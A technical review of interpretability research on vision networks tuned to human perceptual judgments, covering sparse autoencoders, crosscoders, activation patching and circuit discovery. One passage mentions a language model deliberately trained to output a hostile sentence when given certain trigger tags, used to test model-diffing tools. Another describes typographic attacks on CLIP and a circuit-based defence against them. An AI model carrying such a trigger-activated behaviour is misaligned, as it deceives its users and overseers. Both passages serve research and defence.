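| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
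| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

(For the match with images, unrelated descriptions would score about 0.19.)

Participants located the features of ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, better than those of all four networks of the same size with more modern training. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst, so feeling that one has understood a feature is not good evidence of having understood it. The aligned copy started from DINOv2, so alignment had an unusually low score to improve on. The copy reached 86.8, about the same as ViT-B. These two scores come from different studies, but comparing them seems reasonable because the studies agree closely on both DINO networks. Human similarity judgments are therefore not necessary for features that people can locate this well, since training on category labels can also produce them.

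To find out what goes with interpretable features, the researchers correlated the scores with other properties of the networks. One of these is locality, which they measured on the heatmaps. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, $H$ is 0 if all are equally active, 1 if only one is active, and 0.59 if two are equally active. It does not matter whether those two are neighbours or in opposite corners. $H$ measures how few pixels a feature occupies, not whether they lie together.

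| Property of the network | Correlation with clicks | With match of descriptions | With agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse-grained similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse-grained similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine-grained similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine-grained similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
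| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

Only the correlations for locality and for THINGS were significant. The researchers also measured how well the heatmaps can be compressed, to check whether active pixels lie together. Features with more compressible heatmaps tended to be more interpretable, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

Six networks are very few for this kind of analysis, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge. Without ties, a rank correlation across six cases has to reach about 0.89 to be significant in an exact two-sided test, so the result for THINGS is borderline. The study also reports more than 30 such correlations, of which one or two would probably be significant by chance. The evidence is strongest for locality, though three significant results for any one property are weaker evidence than they seem, because the three measures of interpretability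 are highly correlated.

The small sample also affects the claim that interpretability is independent of accuracy. All three correlations with ImageNet accuracy are negative, and a much larger survey, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), found that more accurate networks had less interpretable units. The survey covered 835 networks and more than 70 million units, and it found that interpretability also fell as accuracy rose during training. It automated the older two-image task by replacing the human participant with DreamSim, a similarity model tuned on NIGHTS. DreamSim's scores for nine networks correlated at 0.98 with those from people. In a further experiment, units it had rated as easy or hard were also easy or hard for human participants.

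However, Zimmermann and colleagues scored mostly single neurons or channels. More accurate networks might have more superposition, in which case their features could be as understandable as those of less accurate networks once an SAE has separated them. The score is also risky for comparing DINOv2 with its aligned copy, because a judge tuned on NIGHTS could give higher scores to a network tuned on the same judgments.

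### Why fine-grained alignment helped in one study and not in the other

Tuning DINOv2 on fine-grained judgments made its features much easier to locate. But across the six transformers, the networks that agreed more with people on the same judgments did not have more interpretable features. If anything, their features were less interpretable.

The simplest explanation is that the six networks hardly differ in fine-grained alignment. Their agreement with NIGHTS varies by only about four points, while tuning raised DINOv2's by almost nine. Differences in training data and objective could easily hide a benefit within such a narrow range. The correlation of −0.41 across six networks is consistent with a benefit, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.6. The interval for THINGS, from about 0.1 to nearly 1, overlaps with this one, so the data do not establish that only coarse-grained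 alignment matters.

Alternatively, tuning may have helped by making features more local, regardless of its effect on similarity. Locality was the best predictor across the six networks, and the aligned copy's features looked more local than the original's. Tuning on NIGHTS could plausibly have this effect because the three images in a triplet show the same kind of thing. Features that only identify the category can't distinguish between them, so the network must use details such as the position of a leg. Coarse-grained alignment is a less likely mechanism. Fu and colleagues found that tuning on NIGHTS lowered agreement with people on THINGS. If coarse-grained alignment were the main cause, this should have made features less interpretable.

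Locality would reconcile the two studies, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Nobody has reported $H$ for the aligned copy, although the heatmaps needed to compute it exist. If locality explains the gain, the copy should be about as local as ViT-B, which has almost the same score for clicks. The evidence from DINOv3 is weak. Its training encouraged local features and it scores higher than DINOv2, but the difference was not significant in the study with the aligned copy, and the two models also differ in training scale and data.

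Some of the correlation with locality may also come from the measurements. The researchers compute locality from the same kind of heatmap that they use to score the clicks. They also match descriptions to small crops around each heatmap's peak, which show more of a local feature than of a diffuse one. The networks' ranking changed little when they scored the clicks with a different heatmap method or matched the descriptions to whole images, so the correlation is probably not entirely an artifact. However, participants still learned about each feature from heatmaps, which are easier to read when the feature is local.

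Even if locality is the mechanism, it may not come from the human content of the judgments. Any labels that depend on visible differences between near-identical images could push a network toward local details. A copy of DINOv2 tuned on the same triplets with non-human labels would test this, but that control is missing. One could also train DINOv2 for locality directly, without triplets, and see whether people's scores rise as much.

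### Matching features across networks

Researchers have to match each feature of one network with its counterpart in the other to learn which features alignment has added, removed or changed, because scores for whole networks do not show this.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matches individual units across networks by their activity. It runs the same images through two networks, resizes the activation maps to a common size, and correlates every unit in one network with every unit in the other across all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. This removes one-sided matches, such as when a unit has no real counterpart and its closest match correlates more strongly with many other units. Across a set of image generators, classifiers and self-supervised networks, about 50 shared concepts typically remained, including heads, hands, contours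 and skin tones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies the same idea to networks of increasing size, comparing language models in groups of three and vision models in pairs.

Rosetta Neurons are good evidence that two networks share something, but an unmatched unit is poor evidence of a difference. The feature may be present in the other network and spread over several neurons. Matching SAE features instead of neurons would reduce this problem, and Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, go further by training one SAE for several networks at once. Each network $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and its own list of directions $D^{(i)}$, but entry 12 on the list is meant to stand for the same feature in all of them. At each training step, one randomly chosen network's activations $A^{(i)}$ have to reconstruct those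 of every network:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j}\big\|A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\|_F$$

To find out whether a feature belongs to one network or to all, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often it is active in each and compute the entropy of the shares $p_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{FE}=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

With two networks ($M=2$), a feature active 500 times in each has an entropy of 1, and a feature active 900 times in one network and 100 times in the other has an entropy of 0.47. Two networks could activate a feature equally often but on entirely different images, so the researchers also measure how often a feature is active in all networks on the same image patch.

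Researchers trained a universal sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard classifier. More than 1,000 features were almost equally active in all three networks, and the features that mattered most for reconstruction were usually shared. DINOv2 had the smallest share of joint activity. Some features were active only in DINOv2, such as those for lines that converge in the distance, tilted views and the corners of box-like objects. It would be interesting to see whether its aligned copy keeps these features. If tuning on NIGHTS makes features more local, those that depend on the layout of a whole scene might disappear first. However, Sundaram and colleagues found that such tuning usually improved depth estimation, so the tuned networks seem to keep some information about depth.

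In a universal SAE, a feature may be active in one network and not in another on the same image. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, rule this out. Their SAE adds up each feature's scores across networks, selects the $k$ features with the highest totals, and uses the same selection for all networks. Suppose a photograph of a shovel gives these scores:

| Feature | Standard network | Harmonized network | Total |
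|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Spade | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Grass | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With $k=2$ and a separate selection for each network, the standard one would keep the watermark and the spade, and the harmonized one the spade and the grass. SPARC keeps the watermark and the spade for both, and the difference shows up in their strengths, 5 against 0 for the watermark. SPARC also trains each network's selected features to reconstruct the other networks' activations. On a large image collection, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report a concept overlap between networks of 0.80, compared with 0.22 for universal SAEs. (This is a Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined.)

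The higher overlap makes SPARC better for following a shared feature across networks, but not necessarily for finding differences between them. In SPARC's main experiment, every feature was either used for all the networks or permanently inactive for all of them, as intended. Both methods favor features that help reconstruct every network's activations, so a feature that only the standard network has is less likely to be learned. Reconstruction across networks could even obscure the difference in the watermark example. The harmonized network's encoder has to help reconstruct the standard network's activations, so it may learn to activate the watermark feature whenever something correlated with watermarks is present, such as a certain style of product photograph.

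For a matched pair, it would therefore be safer to begin with a separate SAE for each network, match their features by activity, and examine the ones without a partner. A joint SAE could then confirm which features are shared. (Another kind of joint SAE, the crosscoder, is designed for a network before and after fine-tuning.)

### Why SAE features vary

A feature in one network may also lack a match in the other because SAE training is unstable. An SAE starts from random weights, and many different sets of features reconstruct the activations about equally well, so even two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features.

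Colin and colleagues measured feature stability by training a second SAE with a different random seed for each of their six networks. They counted a feature as stable if its cosine similarity with some feature from the second SAE was above 0.5. This criterion is lenient, since two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. The share of stable features was 83.7% for DINOv2 and 80.4% for ViT-B, but only 50.7% for DINOv3 and 50.1% for CLIP. Keeping only the stable features changed no network's median score for clicks by more than 3.3 points, which suggests that average properties of a network's features can be reliable even when the individual features are not.

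The features an SAE finds also depend on whether it is trained on one network or on several jointly. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their universal SAE, which is trained jointly, with SAEs trained on each network separately. Only 38% of the universal SAE's features for the classifier, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP had a counterpart in the separate SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. These figures are not directly comparable with those for random seeds, because this comparison allowed each feature only one partner, whereas Colin and colleagues let several features match the same one. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds features that separate training may miss, but the two sets of features could equally be different descriptions of the same activations.

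The length of the list also affects which features appear on it. For example, if each photograph in a set shows one of three objects in one of four colours, a list of seven features (three objects and four colours) can describe every photograph, but each photograph needs two active features. A list of twelve can include every combination, such as "red car", so each photograph needs only one. Because an SAE can activate only a fixed number of features at once, a longer list tends to make it replace general features with more specific ones. Both lists describe the photographs correctly, but a researcher who compared them would find no matching features, even if both came from the same network.

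Colin and colleagues used lists of the same length, 7,680 entries, for DINOv2 and its aligned copy. This removes the most obvious problem with the comparison, but perhaps not every problem. If alignment reduced the number of features in the network, the SAE would have more entries for each remaining feature and might divide it more finely. The aligned copy's features would then look more specific and more local because of the SAE. Repeating the comparison with shorter and longer lists would show whether the aligned copy's advantage depends on list length.

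Variation between seeds also provides a baseline for matching. About 84% of DINOv2's features reappear in a second SAE of the same network, so only a clearly lower share in the aligned copy, matched by the same procedure, would suggest that alignment had changed the set of features. The best candidates for a closer look would be features that appear with every seed in one network but with none in the other.

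### Readable features and human-like features

A feature is readable if people can tell from examples what it responds to. It is human-like if human vision relies on the same property in a similar way. A feature can have one of these qualities without the other. A watermark detector is highly readable, since anyone could point to the watermark in a new photograph, but people do not use watermarks to recognize shovels. The IT neurons that Arcaro and colleagues recorded respond to a hat or a box above a body. These neurons are part of a primate visual system, but someone who saw only the images that activate one most might well mistake it for a face detector.

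Colin and colleagues measured readability and found that people can locate the aligned copy's features well, but their results don't show whether people use these features to see. In their six-network study, how closely a network agreed with people about which image regions matter had almost no relation to how readable its features were. They suggest that modern networks may be less readable because they have developed superhuman features, which work well but make little sense to people. These features could also just be diffuse, or the SAEs may have separated them badly.

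Comparing features with brain activity is a more direct test of human-likeness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of six vision networks and used fMRI recordings from eight people who had each seen thousands of photographs. For each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), they found the SAE feature whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's. The best similarity averaged 0.233 for a CLIP transformer, 0.216 for DINOv2 and 0.207 for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet.

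Colin and colleagues tested networks of the same three types and found that ViT-B had the most readable features, followed by CLIP and then DINOv2. The order was different in Mao and colleagues' comparison with the brain, where ViT-B came last and DINOv2 was ahead of it in all eight participants. However, the differences in brain similarity are small, and the two teams trained their SAEs differently. Mao and colleagues used every layer and, for these three networks, one summary vector per image, while Colin and colleagues used the patches of a single late layer. Three networks can't establish a general pattern, but they are enough to show that the most readable network need not be the most brain-like.

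The CRAFT analysis of the two ResNets is closer to a test of human-likeness than the clicking experiments because it started from neurons, but it used monkeys, a face patch and a handful of images. A stronger study would measure both the interpretability and the human-likeness of the same features in a matched pair of networks. Researchers could ask people to locate each feature, compare its activity with recordings from visual cortex, and remove the property it responds to from photographs to see whether people's recognition declines as much as the network's. If alignment improved only people's ability to locate the features, it would have made the network easier to inspect without making its vision more human-like.

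## Comparing circuits and testing them causally

Even a complete and correct list of features would not explain how a network reaches its answers, because later layers may ignore some of them. A circuit claim identifies the earlier features that produce a later one and predicts how the output will change when researchers alter them. The work on the aligned copy of DINOv2 and the CRAFT analysis of the two ResNets both describe features without tracing the connections between them.

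### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best-known early circuits come from InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014. In *Thread: Circuits*, a series of articles that began in 2020, Cammarata and colleagues studied units that each respond to curves of one orientation, such as the upper edge of a ball. They read the circuit directly from the weights. A curve detector has positive weights from earlier units that detect lines and smaller curves running along the curve. For the upper edge of a ball, the lines rise on the left, are flat in the middle and fall on the right. The weights from units that detect lines running across the curve are negative. To test this account, the researchers set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, following the same rule, and these detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

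Similar units appear in many vision networks. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) list curve detectors as candidates for universal features and cite evidence that another kind of early detector also has similar circuits in different networks. Aligned and standard networks may therefore share most of their early circuits, so a search for differences should probably focus on later layers.

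Reading weights worked for curve detectors because single units represented single features and received their input from the layer just below. In a transformer, features are usually spread over many units, and each layer can directly affect every later one. Researchers therefore rely more on interventions.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets an activation to zero and measures how the output changes. Zero may be a value that the activation never takes on real images, though, in which case the output could change just because the later layers received something abnormal. Activation patching avoids this by using a value from another real image:

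1. Run the network on a clean image and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted copy, which lacks the property of interest but is otherwise as similar as possible, and store those activations too.
3. Run the clean image again, replace one activation with its value from the corrupted run, and record the change in the output.

Researchers can also do the reverse and put a clean activation into the corrupted run. This shows whether the activation is enough to restore the answer, whereas step 3 shows whether the answer depends on it.

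Take a small network with a spade feature $p$, a watermark feature $m$, a later feature $t$ for pictures from tool catalogues, and a score $y$ for the label "shovel":

$$t=p+2m,\qquad y=2p+m+t$$

A photograph with a spade and a watermark gives $p=m=1$, so $t=3$ and $y=6$. Painting over the watermark gives $m=0$, $t=1$ and $y=3$. Patching the corrupted value of $m$ into the clean run also lowers the score $y$ to 3, so the watermark contributes 3 points.

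Patching can also target a single connection. If only $t$ receives the corrupted value of $m$, then $t=1$ and $y=2+1+1=4$, so the path through the catalogue feature accounts for 2 of the 3 points. If only the output receives it, then $y=2+0+3=5$, so the direct connection accounts for the remaining point.

Now suppose that researchers compare this network with three others that depend less on watermarks:

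| Network | Activation of the watermark feature | Points through the catalogue feature | Points through the direct connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weaker watermark feature | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Different connections | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No watermark feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network with the weaker feature and the network with different connections give the same scores, 4.5 with the watermark and 3 without it. Patching the whole feature also gives the same result for both. Only patching the connections separately shows that the feature is weaker in one network and that its signal goes to different places in the other.

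Patching can miss a cause when another feature is enough to produce the same output. If the score is the larger of $p$ and $m$, removing the watermark from a photograph of a spade changes nothing, because the spade alone produces the same score. The watermark affects the score only when the spade is hidden. A comparison of an aligned and a standard network should therefore include photographs in which the object is hard to see.

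### Circuits in vision transformers

In a transformer, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between image patches, and a small network that processes each patch separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and all later components take their input from it. A component's input is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier components, and researchers can treat each contribution as an edge between two components and replace it on its own.

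Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use these edges to find the circuit for an ImageNet category. They take 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly, and make the corrupted copies by cutting out the object and letting another model fill the gap with plausible background. With $r_u(x)$ for component $u$'s contribution on the clean image and $r_u(\tilde x)$ for its contribution on the corrupted one, component $v$ receives

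$$\text{in}_v=\sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The search begins with all edges in the circuit and tests them one at a time. If replacing an edge's clean contribution hardly reduces the network's preference for the correct category, the edge leaves the circuit for good. To keep the number of edges manageable, the heads of a layer share one input.

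For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method found circuits that kept fewer than 10% of the edges and still classified photographs of the target category almost perfectly. The best of the faster methods needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. This test uses only photographs of the target category, so a circuit that predicted that category for every image would also pass. Combining the circuits of two categories produced a classifier that could tell them apart without further training, which gives some reassurance that the circuits don't do this.

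A stronger test is to use a circuit to change the network's behaviour. CLIP and similar networks are vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture makes the network answer with that word. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits for 13 such words in OpenCLIP and weakened the signal they carry. Attacks with large text then succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 39.1%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Weakening random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. When the text was on a border around the picture, the defence worked nearly as well but lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

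The usual corrupted images keep the background, so an edge that carries information about the background has nearly the same value in the clean and corrupted runs and drops out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want circuits for objects. In a comparison of harmonized and standard networks, however, it would hide an important difference in how the networks use the background. The standard vision transformer's attribution maps highlight watermarks and backgrounds, but its circuit could appear to be the same as the harmonized one's. Researchers would also need copies of the images in which the object stays and the background or the watermark changes.

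Circuit searches are also somewhat unstable. When two searches for the same category used different photographs, their circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80, for example, have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this variation to redundancy in the network. The backup example shows how redundancy could cause it. A search that removes the watermark edge first must then keep the spade edge, while a search that tests the spade edge first removes it and keeps the watermark edge. But some of the variation may come from the search method, because its result depends on the order of testing and on a threshold. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the instability by guaranteeing that a component will keep its place in a circuit under limited changes to the set of images.

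The overlap between an aligned and a standard network would therefore be evidence of rewiring only if it were clearly lower than the overlap between repeated searches in each of them. An overlap of 0.7 would not be low enough. The measure does respond to real differences, since circuits for related categories, such as two breeds of corgi, overlap more than those for unrelated ones.

### Attribution between features

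Patching edges one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each contribution by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly. Suppose $y$ is the smaller of 1 and $2m$. At $m=1$, the output has reached its maximum and the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of removing the watermark is 0, although removing it actually lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the original and patched values. The gradient is 2 when $m$ is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above, so the average is 1 and the estimate is correct. In the ImageNet transformer, circuits found with plain EAP were hardly better than random ones, and EAP-IG did better but still fell well short of patching each edge.

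Edges between attention heads show where information travels but not what it is about. For that, researchers can compute attributions between the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or similar dictionaries in two places. In one of the cases that Lindsey and colleagues describe, an earlier feature $i$ writes its activation $f_i$ along a direction $d_i$, and a later feature $j$ reads with weights $e_j$. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is then

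$$f_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i)$$

If a car feature has input weights (1, 0.5), a wheel feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2 contributes 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2 to its input. A grass feature with direction (−0.8, 0.6) and the same activation contributes 2 × (−0.8 + 0.3) = −1. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in a language model for words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "particular". Its strongest inputs were features that each responded to one such word.

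These attributions describe the dictionary's approximation of the network, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that the network's computation may differ from it. Attributions are most useful for narrowing thousands of possible connections to a few dozen, which researchers can then test by patching.

### Crosscoders

Comparing connections in two networks requires knowing which features correspond. A crosscoder provides this by learning one dictionary for both. For a standard network $S$ and an aligned network $A$ with activations $x^S$ and $x^A$ on the same image, it computes a single list of feature activations and reconstructs each network with its own directions (leaving out constant terms in the reconstruction):

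$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^S_{\text{enc}}x^S+W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A+b\big),\qquad \hat x^S=\sum_j z_j\,d^S_j,\qquad \hat x^A=\sum_j z_j\,d^A_j$$

The original version minimizes

$$\|x^S-\hat x^S\|^2+\|x^A-\hat x^A\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\big(\|d^S_j\|+\|d^A_j\|\big)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most activations at zero. A universal SAE, by contrast, computes its features from one network at a time.

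If only the standard network has feature $j$, a direction for it in the aligned network would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so $d^A_j$ should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^A_j\|-\|d^S_j\|}{\max(\|d^A_j\|,\|d^S_j\|)}\right)$$

which is 0 for a feature exclusive to the standard network, 1 for one exclusive to the aligned network, and 0.5 for a feature with equally long directions in both.

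Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on two versions of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, from before and after fine-tuning. The features formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each version and nearly all the others shared. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret. Almost all shared features had similar directions in both versions, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. The team suspects that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. In an aligned vision network, such features would be good places to look for changed connections.

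### Shared features that appear exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty makes shared features look exclusive to one model.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose alignment has reduced the strength of the watermark feature from 1 to 0.3, and the feature's activation in the dictionary is 1 whenever a watermark is present. The correct value of $\Delta$ is 0.15, which is outside the range (0 to 0.1) that Minder and colleagues use for features exclusive to the first network. With $\lambda=0.6$, the length $w$ of the direction in the standard network minimizes $(1-w)^2+0.6w$, which gives 0.7. In the aligned network, it minimizes $(0.3-w)^2+0.6w$, which gives 0. $\Delta$ is therefore 0, and a feature that alignment only weakened appears to have vanished.

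The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two exclusive ones. If the feature has a strength of 1 in both networks, a single shared entry has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (times $\lambda$). Two separate entries, one for each network, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well, so training does not favor the correct, shared entry.

Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK reduces both problems. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. It does not penalize long directions, so it does not push a weak feature's direction to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages duplicate entries for one feature because each duplicate takes a place that another feature could use.

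Minder and colleagues also introduced a check called Latent Scaling. For a feature that appears exclusive to one network, it finds the multiple of the feature's direction that best fits each network's activations. In the shrinkage example, the best multiples are 1/0.7 for the standard network and 0.3/0.7 for the aligned one. Their ratio, 0.3, is the feature's true strength in the aligned network relative to the standard one. To tell the two artefacts apart, researchers repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its errors. A shrunken feature shows up in the errors, while a decoupled feature shows up in the reconstruction because other entries have taken its place.

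In a comparison of the language model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version. Most of them failed this check, while most of the seemingly exclusive features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features also tend to mix unrelated things and to be active too often, about ten times as often as shared ones. A shared feature reduces the error in two networks at once, so when the dictionary is too short for every feature, an exclusive one is learned only if it covers several things. As a remedy, they force a small set of features to have the same direction in both networks and penalize the activity of these features much less than that of others.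 These features absorb much of what the networks have in common, which leaves more room for exclusive ones. The team tested this on a language model trained to repeat a hostile sentence in response to certain tags. Most of the exclusive features now had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the trained behaviour.

Crosscoders can also overlook real differences. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares language models of two different designs. It reports that when their activations differ a lot, the standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share, and the features no longer form three clear groups. Some supposedly shared features had opposite directions in the two models. The same problem could affect a comparison of the harmonized and standard vision transformers, because they come from separate training runs.

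The aligned copy of DINOv2 presents a different difficulty, because tuning on about 20,000 triplets may have changed its activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found that standard crosscoders miss such small changes, since features that contribute little to the reconstruction lose out to common shared ones. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and adds a loss that compares the true change in activations with the change those features predict:

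$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\|(x^A-x^S)-\textstyle\sum_{j\in D}z_j\,(d^A_j-d^S_j)\big\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the reserved part. Across ten narrowly fine-tuned language models, this crosscoder found features that could produce or suppress the trained behaviour. Because this method is designed to find differences, it will also find some after fine-tuning unrelated to human judgments, so researchers need a control network to tell which differences matter.

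### Transplanting features

An exclusive feature could still be irrelevant to behaviour. To test for this, Minder and colleagues moved features from the chat version of Gemma into the activations of the base version:

$$h_{\text{hybrid}}=h_{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in T}z_j\,d^{\text{chat}}_j$$

$T$ is the set of features to transplant. They then passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting next-word predictions differed from the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK features, transplanting the half with the highest exclusivity scores closed 50% of the gap between the unmodified base activations and the chat model in the first few words of an answer. The other half closed only 6%, so the ranking identified features that matter for behaviour.

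The dictionary was far from complete, however. Transplanting all its features closed 78% of the gap in the first few words but only 59% over whole answers, where transplanting the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A study of an aligned vision network should measure this remainder too, because it would otherwise overlook any difference missing from the dictionary.

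Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. Kassem and colleagues use a test that helps with this, in which they add the feature's direction to the activations of the original model, which has not been fine-tuned. If this produces the new behaviour, the original model's later layers could already respond to the feature, and fine-tuning probably changed only when the feature becomes active.

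### Circuits for the retina

Work on the retina shows that researchers can extract an explanation from a network trained on neural recordings. Linsley and colleagues cite networks trained from scratch to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. Probing these networks explained why ganglion cells can respond ahead of a moving object, as if anticipating its path, and why many of them fire together when the object suddenly reverses direction.

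Tanaka and colleagues (2019), in *From Deep Learning to Mechanistic Understanding in Neuroscience*, calculated how much each internal unit of such a network contributed to the output during one of these responses. When they kept only the most important units, the resulting small circuits still reproduced the response. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the Retinal Neural Code for Natural Scenes*, found that the internal units of such networks correlated strongly with recordings from the retina's interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. The networks had not been trained on these recordings.

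This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a good prediction of the ganglion cells would be. The equivalent test for object recognition would be to align a network with IT cortex and check whether the circuits leading to its IT-like units resemble recordings from V2 and V4 not used in training. That is considerably harder because the retina has few stages, and the networks had about as many layers, whereas IT cortex lies at the end of a long chain of areas with many feedback connections.

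### The fractured representation hypothesis

Researchers who match features and compare their connections assume that each network represents a property in roughly one place. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training often produces fractured entangled representations. A fractured representation splits one property into several unconnected pieces, such as separate mechanisms for the left and right halves of a symmetrical face. In an entangled representation, changing one property also disturbs others that should be independent.

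Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. One group evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly picked the images they found interesting and the program varied the networks behind them. The researchers trained the other group by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, and it produced nearly identical images, but the internal representations of the two groups looked different. Changing one weight in the evolved skull network could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained one tended to distort the whole picture.

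This result illustrates that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. If the hypothesis holds for large vision networks, aligning a network with human judgments might make its answers more human-like but leave its representation as fractured as before. The harmonizer, for instance, only constrains how the output depends on the pixels.

There are good reasons for doubt, though. Learning that a mouth can open doesn't help a network reproduce a single picture, whereas a classifier is trained on mouths in thousands of positions. Also, unlike the networks trained by gradient descent, the evolved ones descend from networks for many other pictures, grew gradually, and were kept because people liked their pictures. Any of these differences could explain their tidier structure. Finally, comparing single units and weights can make a representation look fractured when it is only rotated,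 so comparing features would be fairer.

Large vision networks also seem to reuse some of their components, since the circuits of related categories overlap and a universal SAE found many features shared by three different networks. But a network could share features across dog breeds and still represent legs separately for dogs and for chairs. One could test for this by removing a feature in one context and measuring the effect in another. If removing a leg feature impaired the recognition of legs on dogs but not on horses, that would suggest fracturing, unless the SAE itself had split one general feature into several specific ones.

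### A design for comparing circuits

DINOv2 and its copy aligned on NIGHTS are the best pair for a first circuit comparison because their feature directions are likely to be comparable, which Latent Scaling and transplants both require.

The study would also need placebo copies of DINOv2, tuned in the same way but on labels that do not come from people. The researchers should check that the placebo labels are about as easy to learn as the human ones, and that tuning on them changes the activations about as much. Otherwise, the placebo copies could differ less from the original because they learned less.

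Several copies of each kind are necessary because two tuning runs with the same data will not give identical networks. With three aligned and three placebo copies, the probability that a measure separates the two groups perfectly by chance is 10% in a two-sided test (2 of the 20 ways to divide six networks). With five of each, it is 0.8% (2 of 252).

Before training any dictionary, researchers could build hybrid networks, for example by joining the original's first eight layers to an aligned copy's last four. If this hybrid agreed with the NIGHTS judgments about as well as the aligned copy does, the gain would not depend on the changes in the first eight layers, and researchers could focus their search on the last four.

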